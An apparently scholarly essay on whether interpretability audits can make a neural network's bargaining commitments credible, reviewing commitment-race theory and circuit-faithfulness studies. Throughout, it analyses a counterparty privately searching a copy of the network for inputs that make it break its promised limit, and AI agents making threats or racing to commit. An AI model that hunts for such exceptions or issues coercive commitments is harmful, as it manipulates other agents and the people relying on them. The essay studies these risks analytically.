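DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a formal example in which two countries dispute a territory. Only the second country knows whether its army is strong. It also has a weak point in one of two places. If its army is strong, it could prove this and avoid a war by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover the weak point, which the first country could then attack by surprise, so it keeps them out. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little territory, and war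 follows whenever the army is strong. A's weights pose a similar problem because they are B's best evidence that the network will refuse low offers and also B's best means of finding a low offer it will accept.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is conditional disclosure. Each player submits a program that reveals private information only if the other player's program will respond as agreed. They prove that this makes efficient outcomes possible in cases where ordinary disclosure fails. Similarly, A could show its weights only to a program that will check them and never search for exceptions. But A would then need assurance about B's program, and if that program is also a neural network, A has the same verification problem B had.

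### Committing in a hurry

So far B has responded to a commitment that A has already made, but both sides may prepare commitments at the same time. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), divides such an interaction into two phases. In the first, each AI agent can restrict the program that will bargain for it, open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or use the time to think and develop better ways of committing. The second phase begins at a time $T$, when both agents know which single program the other has committed to. The programs then make their demands. If these are incompatible, each program does whatever its agent has chosen for that case, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict.

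DiGiovanni lists interpretability tools among the means of making commitments verifiable, but for simplicity assumes that all commitments are fully credible. Exceptions make it unclear when the agents know each other's programs, and therefore when $T$ arrives. If knowing a program means having the right file, $T$ arrives once both agents have checked that the weights match. If it means knowing how the program will respond to any input the other side might send, $T$ may never arrive for a large network.

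Agents may also have reasons not to wait for a thorough check. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will give in to credible threats, and will make threats themselves when they expect the other side to yield. The agent who commits first can take most of what is at stake, so both have an incentive to commit before they have thought carefully. If the agent is a neural network, committing early leaves less time to audit it and less time for a red team to look for exceptions.

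In the illustration, suppose that $q$ is 50% today and that a month of further work would reduce it to 10%. If A commits today and B can search privately, A expects 45. If A waits and is still first, A expects 57. If B commits first, with a demand for 60 and a network in which A can find no exceptions, A gets 40. With $r$ as the chance that B commits first during that month, waiting is better if

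$$57(1-r)+40r>45$$

This holds as long as $r$ is below 12/17, or about 71%, so hurrying is worthwhile only if B is more likely than that to act first. Unreliable commitments also reduce the reward for the side that commits first. At $q=50\%$, that side expects 45, and the side that searches expects 55 minus the cost of the search. An agent who understood this would rather go second, but one who took a good faithfulness score as proof of reliability would still hurry to commit first.

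*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that there is no real time pressure to commit, because an agent can choose its own commitment before looking at the other's, so an earlier commitment can't influence it. Within days its author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might do better by yielding to opponents who committed to a rigid demand without foreseeing that it would yield, which could make rigid demands worthwhile again.

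If both agents decline to look at what the other has committed to, they may also make demands that can't both be met. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each bind a successor to demanding 60% of a resource, and neither can verify what the other has done until after a delay. By then, neither can back down. A longer audit reduces the number of exceptions, but it also lengthens this delay and so can make a clash more likely.

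A bargainer could add a clause that drops the demand if the other side has made an incompatible one. The Center points out that the other side could exploit such a clause by demanding more. In a follow-up essay, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni explains that an agent may refuse to inspect the other's program for a similar reason. That program might be written to demand more from anyone who inspects it before committing, on the assumption that they are checking what they would have to accept. If B reasons this way, B never reads A's audit, and even a perfect audit has no effect.

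The Center proposes making clashes less damaging through safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. In one version, each program keeps its usual demands, but if those demands clash, both programs propose outcomes that are better for both sides than conflict, and adopt one if their proposals match. Macé and colleagues, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024), summarize a result showing that agents who are sufficiently transparent to each other can each have an incentive to use strategies that guarantee everyone at least their least preferred trade.

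In the illustration, this could mean that B still gets 40 after a failed live attempt. It would prevent the outcome in which both get nothing, but it would also make the attempt free, because

$$70q+40(1-q)>40$$

for any $q$ above zero. A could exclude counterparties who try to manipulate the network, but the network would then have to recognize manipulation, and it might make exceptions there too. The Center raises a related concern that agents will demand more if they expect a safe Pareto improvement to soften the conflict. It suggests that their counterparts would take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands.

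### Does a commitment have to hold every time?

A threat can work even if the other side knows that it may not be carried out. Schelling gives a formula for how likely punishment has to be. Take the other player's gain from getting away with defiance as 1, and the loss from punishment as $X$, both compared with complying. The threat works if the probability of punishment exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+X}$$

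In the illustration, B gains 30 by succeeding and loses 40 by failing, so $X$ is 4/3 and the probability of refusal must exceed 3/7, or about 43%. This is the earlier 57% threshold, stated from A's side. Schelling adds that a less certain threat may be preferable, because the threatener might have misjudged the opponent and have to carry out the threat.

This is a good reply for live attempts, where B faces the same uncertainty as A, but a private search removes B's uncertainty. In Schelling's examples, neither side can control whether a limited war grows into a general one, and the attacker cannot run the crisis a million times in private and choose the version that ends well. B can do this with a copy of the network. Once B has found an exception, the chance of a refusal on that input is close to zero, even if the average across inputs is 99.9%.

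Reliability may also matter more when there are more than two parties. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* analyzes players who declare that they will reject any proposal below some threshold, when each declaration binds them only with a certain probability. If an agreement needs everyone's consent, the players can avoid waste only if that probability is high enough and the group is small enough. If it needs only a majority, they always avoid waste.

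Reputation could deter B from using an exception. If A would refuse to deal with B again, and B values those future dealings at more than 30, exploiting the network isn't worthwhile. Schelling also suggests that loopholes are less inviting when a country has a reputation for sometimes reacting where it doesn't have to. But repetition can make a search more valuable. If B will face the same network in 1,000 negotiations, an exception that keeps working is worth 30,000 units, and a search costing one unit pays for itself if its chance of success is at least one in 30,000. A would have to notice the pattern and repair the network, which is difficult if B uses a different name each time. Kokotajlo doubts that concern for reputation will stop advanced AIs from giving in to threats as often as it stops people, because the threats could be more devastating and the AIs may not expect to meet many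 other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness.

Some people think B shouldn't yield to a demand like A's. In a reply to *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, one commenter argues that refusing unfair offers, even when that means getting nothing, deters others from racing to commit. If B considers 50 fair, then instead of looking for exceptions, B could accept the demand for 60 with a probability just under 5/6. A would then expect slightly less than 50, and if A foresaw this, A would have no reason to make the demand.

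This works only if A learns of B's rule in time and shares B's idea of fairness. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that have each committed to punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing gains fairly. When they meet years later, they fight an all-out war. B's rule is also itself a commitment, so if B relies on a neural network to carry it out, A can search that network for a message that makes it accept 40 every time.

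## What it means for a network's mechanism to differ in a new situation

The value of a commitment like A's depends on how likely the other side is to find an exception. Interpretability researchers have run many experiments that take a circuit from familiar prompts to unfamiliar ones. Most of these measure whether the circuit still explains the network, which is a separate question from whether the network still does what its owner promised. A network can reach the same decision through a different mechanism, or a different decision through the same one.

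### Four outcomes of an unfamiliar message

Suppose the house seller sends a message unlike any in the audit. The mechanism behind the reply may change, and so may the reply.

| Mechanism | Behaviour | Example from the house sale |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The seller asks for $18,000 instead of $17,000. The same comparison triggers a refusal. |
| Different | Same | The seller asks for $17,000 in Portuguese. Other components produce the refusal. |
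| Same | Different, but predictable | The seller asks for £15,000, which is worth more than $16,000. The circuit compares only the numbers, so the network accepts. |
| Same or different | Not what the circuit predicts | The seller describes a medical emergency, and the network accepts $17,000. |

Only the medical emergency is an exception. The offer in pounds also costs the buyer money, but anyone who knew from the audit that the circuit ignores currency could have foreseen the loss. That flaw is in the buyer's promise, and the buyer can fix the promise before the negotiation starts.

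The refusal in Portuguese is consistent with the promise, but the seller has reason to investigate it because it comes from a mechanism the auditors didn't check. Their faithfulness score is therefore no evidence about that mechanism. The network may compare the price with the limit in some other way, or it may seldom agree to anything in Portuguese. In the second case, a seller who keeps asking may eventually get an acceptance.

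The usual experiment runs the old circuit alone on new prompts and compares it with the full network. This can't distinguish these outcomes by itself. If the two match poorly, the network's own answers may still be right. One would expect a good match if the network used the same mechanism on the new prompts, as it seems to have done in the sequence-completion task that Rai and colleagues used.

### Brackets nested deeper than in training

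In an early controlled demonstration, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2, on strings of nested brackets with 20 bracket types. Their paper, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, used this task because it is exactly defined, which let the researchers control precisely what would be new. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The training strings were nested at most ten levels deep. The models were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

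The researchers then simplified the attention head that finds the open bracket. This head compares internal vectors, and one simplification kept only the few directions in which those vectors vary most. With four directions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements it made errors that the original did not, so anyone who had studied the simplified model would have wrongly expected the original to fail there too.

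Another simplification, which made the head attend only to the bracket with the highest score, erred in the other direction. It matched the original on both familiar and new arrangements, but got slightly more answers right on deeper nesting. This kind of error is more dangerous for a bargaining partner because the explanation is more reliable than the network it describes. An explanation can also pass one test on unfamiliar inputs and fail another.

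The same experiment produced both predictable and unpredicted mistakes. At shallower depths, a version with eight directions made errors much like the original's, as both tended to attend to a bracket two levels too high or too low. The vectors strongly encode whether a depth is odd or even, so the mechanism would lead one to expect mistakes such as confusing depth 6 with depth 8. Beyond depth ten, the two models' errors diverged.

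Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java functions. When they simplified one head at a time, the simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The drop was largest where the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one particular head cut agreement there to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. Java functions with deeper nesting than the training data caused no visible gap, perhaps because code written by people offers other clues to the correct bracket. These experiments simplified individual heads in small models, so they don't show how a whole circuit behaves on new inputs.

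### Names that occur twice or three times

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small can be tested this way. Its supposed algorithm discards any name that occurs more than once, so repeating both names should make it fail. Wang and colleagues tried such prompts on the full network. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also ran the circuit alone on them.

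They inserted "Mary was happy" before the clause in which John gives something away, so that both names occur twice. In another variant, they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary is mentioned three times. The right answer is still "Mary". They measured the average logit difference and the faithfulness ratio on 200 prompts of each kind.

| Mentions of the right name | Full network | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
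|---|---|---|---|
| One (original prompts) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The network's preference for the right name weakens with each repetition, while the circuit's stays strong. With three mentions, the network's average preference corresponds to odds of about 3.4 to 1 for "Mary", and the circuit's to about 24 to 1. If each picked one of the two names at random with those odds, the network would be wrong about 23% of the time and the circuit about 4%.

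The verbal algorithm and the isolated circuit therefore give conflicting predictions. The algorithm leaves no name to output. Amending it to discard the most frequent name makes it output "John" on the longest prompts. The circuit predicts "Mary" by a wide margin. The real network's behavior falls in between, so an auditor who had shown the seller both the description and the circuit would have given two wrong accounts of how the network handles these prompts.

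The circuit's success comes from the way the experimenters isolate it. The circuit includes only certain paths into and between its heads, and the ablation averages out all the others. In the original prompts only "John" occurs twice, so the only path into the heads that detect repetition starts at the second "John". When "Mary" also occurs twice, the following happens:

1. In the full network, the heads that detect repetition respond to both names and pass both signals on.
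2. In the isolated circuit, averages replace the signal from the second "Mary", because that path contributed little on the original prompts and the circuit leaves it out.
3. The S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from repeated names, now receive a clear signal about "John" alone.
4. The name mover heads avoid "John" and copy "Mary".

The ablation thus removes the information that makes the sentence difficult. Nainani and colleagues call this *S2 hacking*, after the second mention of the subject, and traced it through the attention heads. One S-inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names in the full network, but in the isolated circuit it gives the second "John" more than twice as much attention as the second "Mary". Other S-inhibition heads attend much more to "John" even in the full network, which may be why the network still usually answers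 correctly.

The house buyer's auditors could make the same mistake. The seller's personal circumstances may not have affected the answer in their sample negotiations, in which case their circuit has no path for such information. If they test the circuit alone on a message about a medical emergency, the ablation will replace the activations carrying that information with averages, and the circuit will refuse $17,000 as it always does. The full network receives the whole message and could answer differently. A strong result from an isolated circuit on unusual prompts is therefore reassuring only if the full network gives the same answers.

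### Why the researchers still saw good generalization

Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that do explain the network on the new prompts. When they restored the paths from the second "Mary", the circuit's logit difference fell from 2.722 to 1.621, which was only slightly closer to the network's 2.118. For prompts with three mentions, they also restored the paths from the third, and the circuit's logit difference fell from 3.174 to 0.974, much closer to the network's 1.227. Faithfulness was then 0.765 and 0.79, respectively.

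These repairs were small. The original circuit has 26 heads and 110 connections, and the new ones have the same 26 heads and 120 or 130 connections, so the overlap is 100% in heads and 92% or 85% in connections ($110/120$ and $110/130$). The researchers had no reason to expect this much overlap, since a new prompt format might have needed an entirely different circuit. Instead, the network seems to apply the same machinery to another repeated name, and they conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well.

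This is a reasonable conclusion about how GPT-2 small is organized. The overlap in connections is weaker evidence than it looks, since the researchers built the new circuits by adding to the old one. But when they repeated the original search for important heads on the new prompts, the same name movers and S-inhibition heads ranked highest.

The few missing connections matter more to a bargaining partner than the many shared ones. On the prompts with three mentions, 20 missing connections account for the difference between a circuit that far outperforms the network and one that roughly follows it. An auditor who reported only that all 26 heads were still in use would not have alerted the seller that the network's preference had fallen by almost two thirds.

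### Different circuits behind the same answer

Even on ordinary IOI prompts, one circuit may cover several mechanisms. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method identifies which components caused each attention head to attend to a particular word, and the narrow channel, or signal, through which they did so. They used 15 wordings and two name orders, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly.

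In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, according to whether the right name came first or second in the opening pair. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they fell into more groups, divided by wording. One of GPT-2's name mover heads was active in both groups but received very different signals in each. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responded to that mark. When the right name came first, the mark could not identify that name, and the network relied on looser cues about sentence structure.

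A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues consider them suggestive rather than conclusive. If the descriptions are right, they show how finding different mechanisms behind the same answer can help predict exceptions. The rule "Choose the second item in the pair" works as long as the prompt contains one pair of names in the expected order. A sentence with three people in it would therefore be a natural case to test for failure, but nothing in the three-step algorithm would have suggested testing it.

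A milder version of the same difference appeared across languages. In the multilingual model mGPT, translations of the IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components as the English originals, but the signals partly depended on the language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though this correlation is tentative because it rests on only six pairs of languages. So the buyer can't assume that the refusal mechanism is identical in Portuguese just because the same heads are active.

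### What overlapping circuits are worth as evidence

Rai and colleagues found that circuits transferred in both directions in fewer than a third of 136 pairs of prompt variants. They take the failures to transfer as evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. They also show that an ordinary faithfulness score can fail to reveal this. They mixed simple additions with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. A circuit found on additions alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on additions and −0.17 on the boxes. A circuit found on the boxes alone scored 0.60 on the boxes and 0.12 on additions. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on additions and 0.70 on the boxes.

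Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections also belonged to one or both of the separate circuits, so it combined two mechanisms, and it scored very well on both. The buyer's auditors could get a similar result if their sample contained two kinds of negotiation. They might then describe a single rule for refusing high prices when the network has two, and the seller would want to know what determines which one the network uses.

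*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is the strongest warning against reading too much into differences between circuits. In it, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Five Pythia models had to continue a repeated sequence of random words, so after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer was "D". The researchers extracted 75 circuits using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control group.

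The circuits varied mostly because the search procedure has to choose among several sets of connections that work about equally well, and this variation made them look specialized. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits from the same band, extracted from different samples of words, overlapped by only 0.385.

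Makou and colleagues then tested the effects of these differences. Connections selected for only one band improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five groups recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. When the researchers copied the network's internal state from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time in these models, as it did within a band. In the largest model, however, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, while circuits found on more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

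To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first word of the prompt determined whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a table it had memorized. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for circuits extracted repeatedly under the same rule. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other.

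These results are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues and of Franco and colleagues. Replacing common words with rare ones does not change the required computation, but changing the order of names or the position of an object may. In all of these studies, overlap was also a poor guide to whether circuits transfer. Among Rai and colleagues' pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 when circuits transferred in both directions and 0.55 when they transferred in only one.

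High overlap can also come from components that the network uses for almost everything, rather than from a stable mechanism for the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models on six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice questions, and extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. They defined a task's circuit as the components that appeared for at least half of its prompts. When the components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, 88.6% of the typical prompt's circuit came from this common set. But disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's.

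Individual neurons gave the opposite result. Disabling a task's own neurons did 29.4 points more damage than disabling another task's, so these circuits were specific to their tasks, but only 3.9% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit came from the common set. A second search method showed the same contrast, although the two methods selected largely different components. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between one method's circuits for two different tasks.

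This makes the 100% overlap in the IOI study less reassuring. The comparison isn't exact, because the IOI circuit consists only of attention heads, whereas 14 of the 17 components that Li and Subramani found in all six circuits of one Llama model were MLP blocks. Still, the same components may be active in a negotiation, an addition and a science question, and the seller needs to know what they will do with a particular message.

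### When the opponent picks the variation

Testing ordinary variations of a prompt can be an easy way to refute a commitment. If the full network accepts $17,000 in even one of the new formats, the seller has a way round the limit without any sophisticated search. An opponent can also learn from such tests where to look. On prompts that repeat both names, Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 small does better when the right name comes first, apparently because one early head attends mostly to whichever name appears first. If the right answer is Mary, someone who wanted the wrong one would therefore mention John first.

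Good results across many variants are harder to interpret, partly because researchers who want to explain a competent network often leave out its failures when choosing prompts. Franco and colleagues traced only correctly answered prompts, Rai and colleagues used only tasks that each model could do reasonably well, and Friedman and colleagues counted only the code predictions that the original model got right. This filtering is sensible for studying a mechanism, but in a study of the buyer's network it would remove every negotiation in which the network accepted too high a price.

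The variants also tend to change one thing at a time. Suppose a message has ten features, such as language, currency and topic order, each with four settings. Testing a standard message and every change to a single feature takes 31 tests, but the settings can be combined into $4^{10}$, or more than a million, kinds of message. The auditors learn little about the combinations they didn't try, and the seller can choose any of them.

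Some attacks become less promising when a mechanism stays the same across many variants of the input. After the experiments on word frequency, a seller would have little reason to expect rare words alone to switch a copying network to another mechanism. If the buyer's auditors found that the mechanism behind refusals also stayed the same across languages, currencies and levels of politeness, the seller would have to try less obvious inputs.

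But a mechanism can depend on something as small as the cue in the two-rule experiment. Makou and colleagues could detect the second mechanism because they had inserted the cue themselves and had both kinds of prompt to compare. An auditor who had only prompts with the first cue could have varied every other word, extracted nearly the same circuit each time, and had no reason to suspect that a different first word would make the network ignore the rest of the prompt.

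## Large errors inside the verified prompts

A seller may not need an unfamiliar message, because a circuit can match its network well on average over the verified prompts and still be badly wrong about some of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested how wrong three published circuits could be on the tasks for which other researchers had found them.

One was the IOI circuit. Another, also in GPT-2 small, handles the *greater-than* task, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The last came from a four-layer model that completes a *docstring*, the description of a Python function, by naming the function's next parameter.

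### A million pairs of prompts

For each task, the researchers did the following:

1. They drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones, which have the same form but lack the clue to the answer. A corrupted IOI prompt names three different people, so no name occurs twice.
2. They paired every ordinary prompt with every corrupted prompt, which gave a million pairs.
3. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the ordinary prompt, while every connection outside the circuit carried the signal it would carry on the corrupted prompt. Researchers call this *resample ablation*.
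4. They calculated the KL divergence between the full network's output on the ordinary prompt and the circuit's output.
5. They looked at the highest percentiles and the maximum of these divergences, as well as the mean.

They then repeated the test on a million pairs matched as in the original datasets. In a matched IOI pair, for example, both prompts mention the same object and place.

| Task | Any pairing: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Matched pairing: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
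|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the network is almost certain of its answer, a divergence of 5 means the circuit gives that answer a probability below 1%. So even the average IOI result was poor with any pairing.

The prompts behind the largest errors look harmless. The worst IOI pair used the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The network completed it with "Tiffany", and the circuit completed it with "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that components outside the circuit become active when the gift is romantic. The other four pairs involve a basketball, so romance can't be the whole explanation.

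In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit predicted "file" in all seven, although the function it was supposed to describe had no such parameter. The name came from the corrupted prompt, through connections outside the circuit.

The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst pairs, its top answer matched the network's. The researchers also think they could have predicted which prompts would be worst. After 1694, only five endings are correct, while nearly all endings are correct in the corrupted prompts, whose years end in 01.

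### Errors that the pairing creates

One could object that the mixed pairs cause the errors. In the Tiffany example, the circuit processes a basketball at a house while the rest of the network processes a drink in a garden, a state that no message could produce.

The researchers reply that the three-step IOI algorithm uses neither the object nor the place, so changing them should make no difference. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply a similar standard. They split a network's weights into small parts and require that any combination of the parts an input doesn't need can be removed without changing the output. During training, their method searches for the most damaging combinations.

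The matched pairs show that the objection is partly right. Matching reduced the mean IOI divergence from 5.15 to 0.59 and the largest greater-than divergence from 5.31 to 0.60. But the long tail remained for the other two tasks, including IOI, where the worst matched pair was about 15 standard deviations above the mean.

Two details make the figures for mixed pairs hard to interpret. In one of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit and the network both rank "Allison" first, yet the reported divergence is 13.50. With about 50,000 possible tokens, the circuit's top-ranked token must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,000, so even if the network gave "Allison" all the probability, the divergence could be no more than about 11. The worst greater-than pair, a dispute starting in 1694 and a voyage starting in 1601, differs from a matched pair only in the noun, but no matched pair exceeded 0.60.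 This may be because the calculation also counted predictions at earlier words, where a different noun or object would matter.

The matched results are therefore better evidence, and they still show large errors for IOI. In all ten of the worst examples that the researchers list from these results, the network gives the right name and the circuit confidently gives the wrong one. All ten use the same wording, in which two people "had a lot of fun" somewhere, and eight involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring.

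The mixed pairs are still useful to a bargaining partner because they test whether components outside the circuit can change the answer when they carry signals from a different situation, and the "file" errors show that they can. But the seller can't send one message to the circuit and another to the rest of the network, so the seller would still have to find a single message that has this effect.

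### What a percentile leaves out

The maximum of a sample is a lower limit on the true worst case. The largest matched IOI divergence was 8.83, but another million pairs might contain a larger one. The IOI prompts also mention only eight objects, and the researchers think the circuit might do very badly on others.

A percentile is easier to estimate reliably, and they prove how many samples it takes. Draw $n$ independent divergences and sort them. To estimate the value $x_a$ that a fraction $a$ of all divergences fall below, choose a safety margin $\epsilon$ and take the $\lceil (a+\epsilon)n\rceil$-th smallest divergence in the sample as the estimate $\hat{x}$. This estimate is too low only if at least that many samples lie below $x_a$, and each sample does so with probability $a$. The chance that the estimate is high enough is therefore

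$$\Pr(\hat{x}\ge x_a)=F_{\mathrm{Binom}}\big(\lceil (a+\epsilon)n\rceil-1;\;n,\;a\big)$$

where $F_{\mathrm{Binom}}$ is the cumulative binomial distribution, here the probability of at most that many successes in $n$ tries.

For the 99th percentile, with a margin of 0.005 and 95% confidence, $n$ is 1,049. The estimate is the 1,044th smallest divergence, which is the sixth largest. On average, ten or eleven samples lie above the true 99th percentile. The estimate is too low only if five or fewer do, which has about a 5% chance of happening.

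The theorem doesn't apply directly to the million mixed pairs, because they reuse the same 1,000 prompts and so aren't independent. Cautiously counting them as 1,000 independent samples gives a confidence of about 93% for the 99th percentile.

If the house buyer's auditors test 1,049 independent negotiations and the sixth largest divergence is 0.2, they can be 95% confident that the divergence is at most 0.2 in 99% of negotiations like these. The remaining 1% could all be complete reversals. A seller who samples at random will reach that 1% about once in 100 tries, and can then vary the most promising messages step by step. The auditors could aim for the 99.9th percentile instead, but with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 they would need 31,236 samples. One negotiation in 1,000 would still be uncovered, and no finite number of samples would cover them all.

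### The network's own mistakes

In the worst IOI pairs, the network was right and the circuit was wrong. Such errors would not help the house seller, who wants the opposite case, in which the circuit refuses $17,000 and the network accepts.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce their networks' wrong answers. They ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 ordinary IOI prompts, without the extra repetitions that make the task harder, and it scored the wrong name above the right one on 884. They then tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand and circuits found by three automated methods. When they replaced the signals outside each circuit with averages, the circuits matched the network's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

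The hand-found circuit reproduced 99.5% of the network's right answers but only 15.2% of its wrong ones. The network makes so few mistakes that overall agreement mostly measures whether the circuit can do the task. The circuit agreed with the network on about 98.8% of prompts, but a rule that always gives the right name would agree on 99.1%, and that rule contains no information about the network.

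The rarity of mistakes doesn't fully explain why circuits fail to reproduce them. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2 had answered 38.4% of the examples used to find a circuit wrongly. A circuit with 1% of the connections still reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Circuits may also miss mistakes because these tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with equally close right answers, several of the gaps on science questions shrank, but all the IOI gaps remained. One exception to the overall pattern is an automatically found docstring circuit, which reproduced 69.4% of the wrong answers and 65.6% of the right ones.

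The mistakes that the IOI circuit failed to reproduce came largely from components it leaves out. The researchers searched for attention heads to restore at particular word positions, and added 63 head-position combinations. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 mistakes, the share of mistakes reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on the right answers fell slightly, from 99.34% to 98.93%.

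Many of the newly reproduced mistakes depended on the object in the sentence. The restored heads carry information about the object to the S-inhibition heads, which suppress the wrong name less strongly as a result. When the researchers replaced that information with what the heads would have read from the word "snack", the right name again ranked above the wrong one in 107 of the 137 mistakes. The three-step algorithm doesn't mention the object, but this study and the adversarial test both suggest that the object matters. In the house sale, the seller's choice of topic could similarly affect a circuit that supposedly compares two numbers.

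The buyer's auditors could find mistakes this common without a circuit, by running the whole network on their samples and counting acceptances. They would need the circuit to predict which other messages are likely to cause acceptances, and a circuit that refuses in 85% of the cases where the network wrongly accepts is a poor guide to that.

### How much one prompt can show

Results for single prompts need some care. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that extremely bad scores on single prompts are largely harmless. They measure how much the output shifts between a corrupted prompt and an ordinary one, both for the circuit ($Q_C$) and for the full network ($Q_M$). Their measure of unfaithfulness is

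$$U=\left|1-\frac{Q_C}{Q_M}\right|$$

If the network's preference shifts by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, $U$ is 20, although the two shifts differ by only 0.20. The researchers found that extreme scores usually occur when $Q_M$ is close to zero. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 connections scored 0.267, but the score rose to about 80 when they added more connections.

They also point out that agreement on a single input is very weak evidence that a circuit and a network follow the same algorithm, because two very different functions can have the same value at one point. Adding components may even bring the circuit closer to the network overall while moving it further away on that input.

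The problem with dividing by a small number doesn't affect the adversarial test, which uses KL divergence, because KL divergence isn't a ratio of this kind. Wu and colleagues report that their own trials with KL divergence didn't change their conclusions. The matched IOI errors aren't just artefacts of scale, because the circuit names a different person from the network.

The point about agreement is a good reason to distrust a short list of successes, but the failures are no less important. If the buyer claims that the circuit predicts the network's reply to every verified prompt, one clear disagreement refutes the claim, even though one agreement hardly supports it.

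More seriously, ablation can distort both good and bad scores, which helps explain why the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits can do worse on new prompts. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, the circuit with the better KL score did worse in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which of four automated methods had found the circuits. The two circuits probably performed similarly in most of these pairs, because the average loss from choosing the wrong one was less than two percentage points for each method. These figures are for resample ablation, and some other kinds of ablation produced more errors and larger losses.

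The paper attributes many of these errors to *context distortion*. As in the tests with repeated names, the replaced signals change what the circuit's own components receive, and a circuit may score well because it copes with the replacements. To test this, the researchers selected 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the network's original signals. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

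In a negotiation, the buyer's network runs with all its own signals, so an auditor who finds a large divergence should run the full network on the same message before calling the divergence an exception.

### Another sample, another circuit

Circuit searches are also less stable than a single published diagram suggests. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, 2026) calculated the exact effect of each connection on each prompt in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. The faster approximations that most researchers use varied more, often by more than the average.

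They then made 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts, and searched for a circuit in each. Averaged over three models and three tasks, two such circuits had an overlap of 0.561. The circuits' answers differed from the network's 44% of the time. With paraphrased prompts, the overlap rose to 0.799 and the disagreement fell to 15%. But the paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement, a task on which one model's circuits disagreed with the model about three quarters of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show that rewording matters less than resampling.

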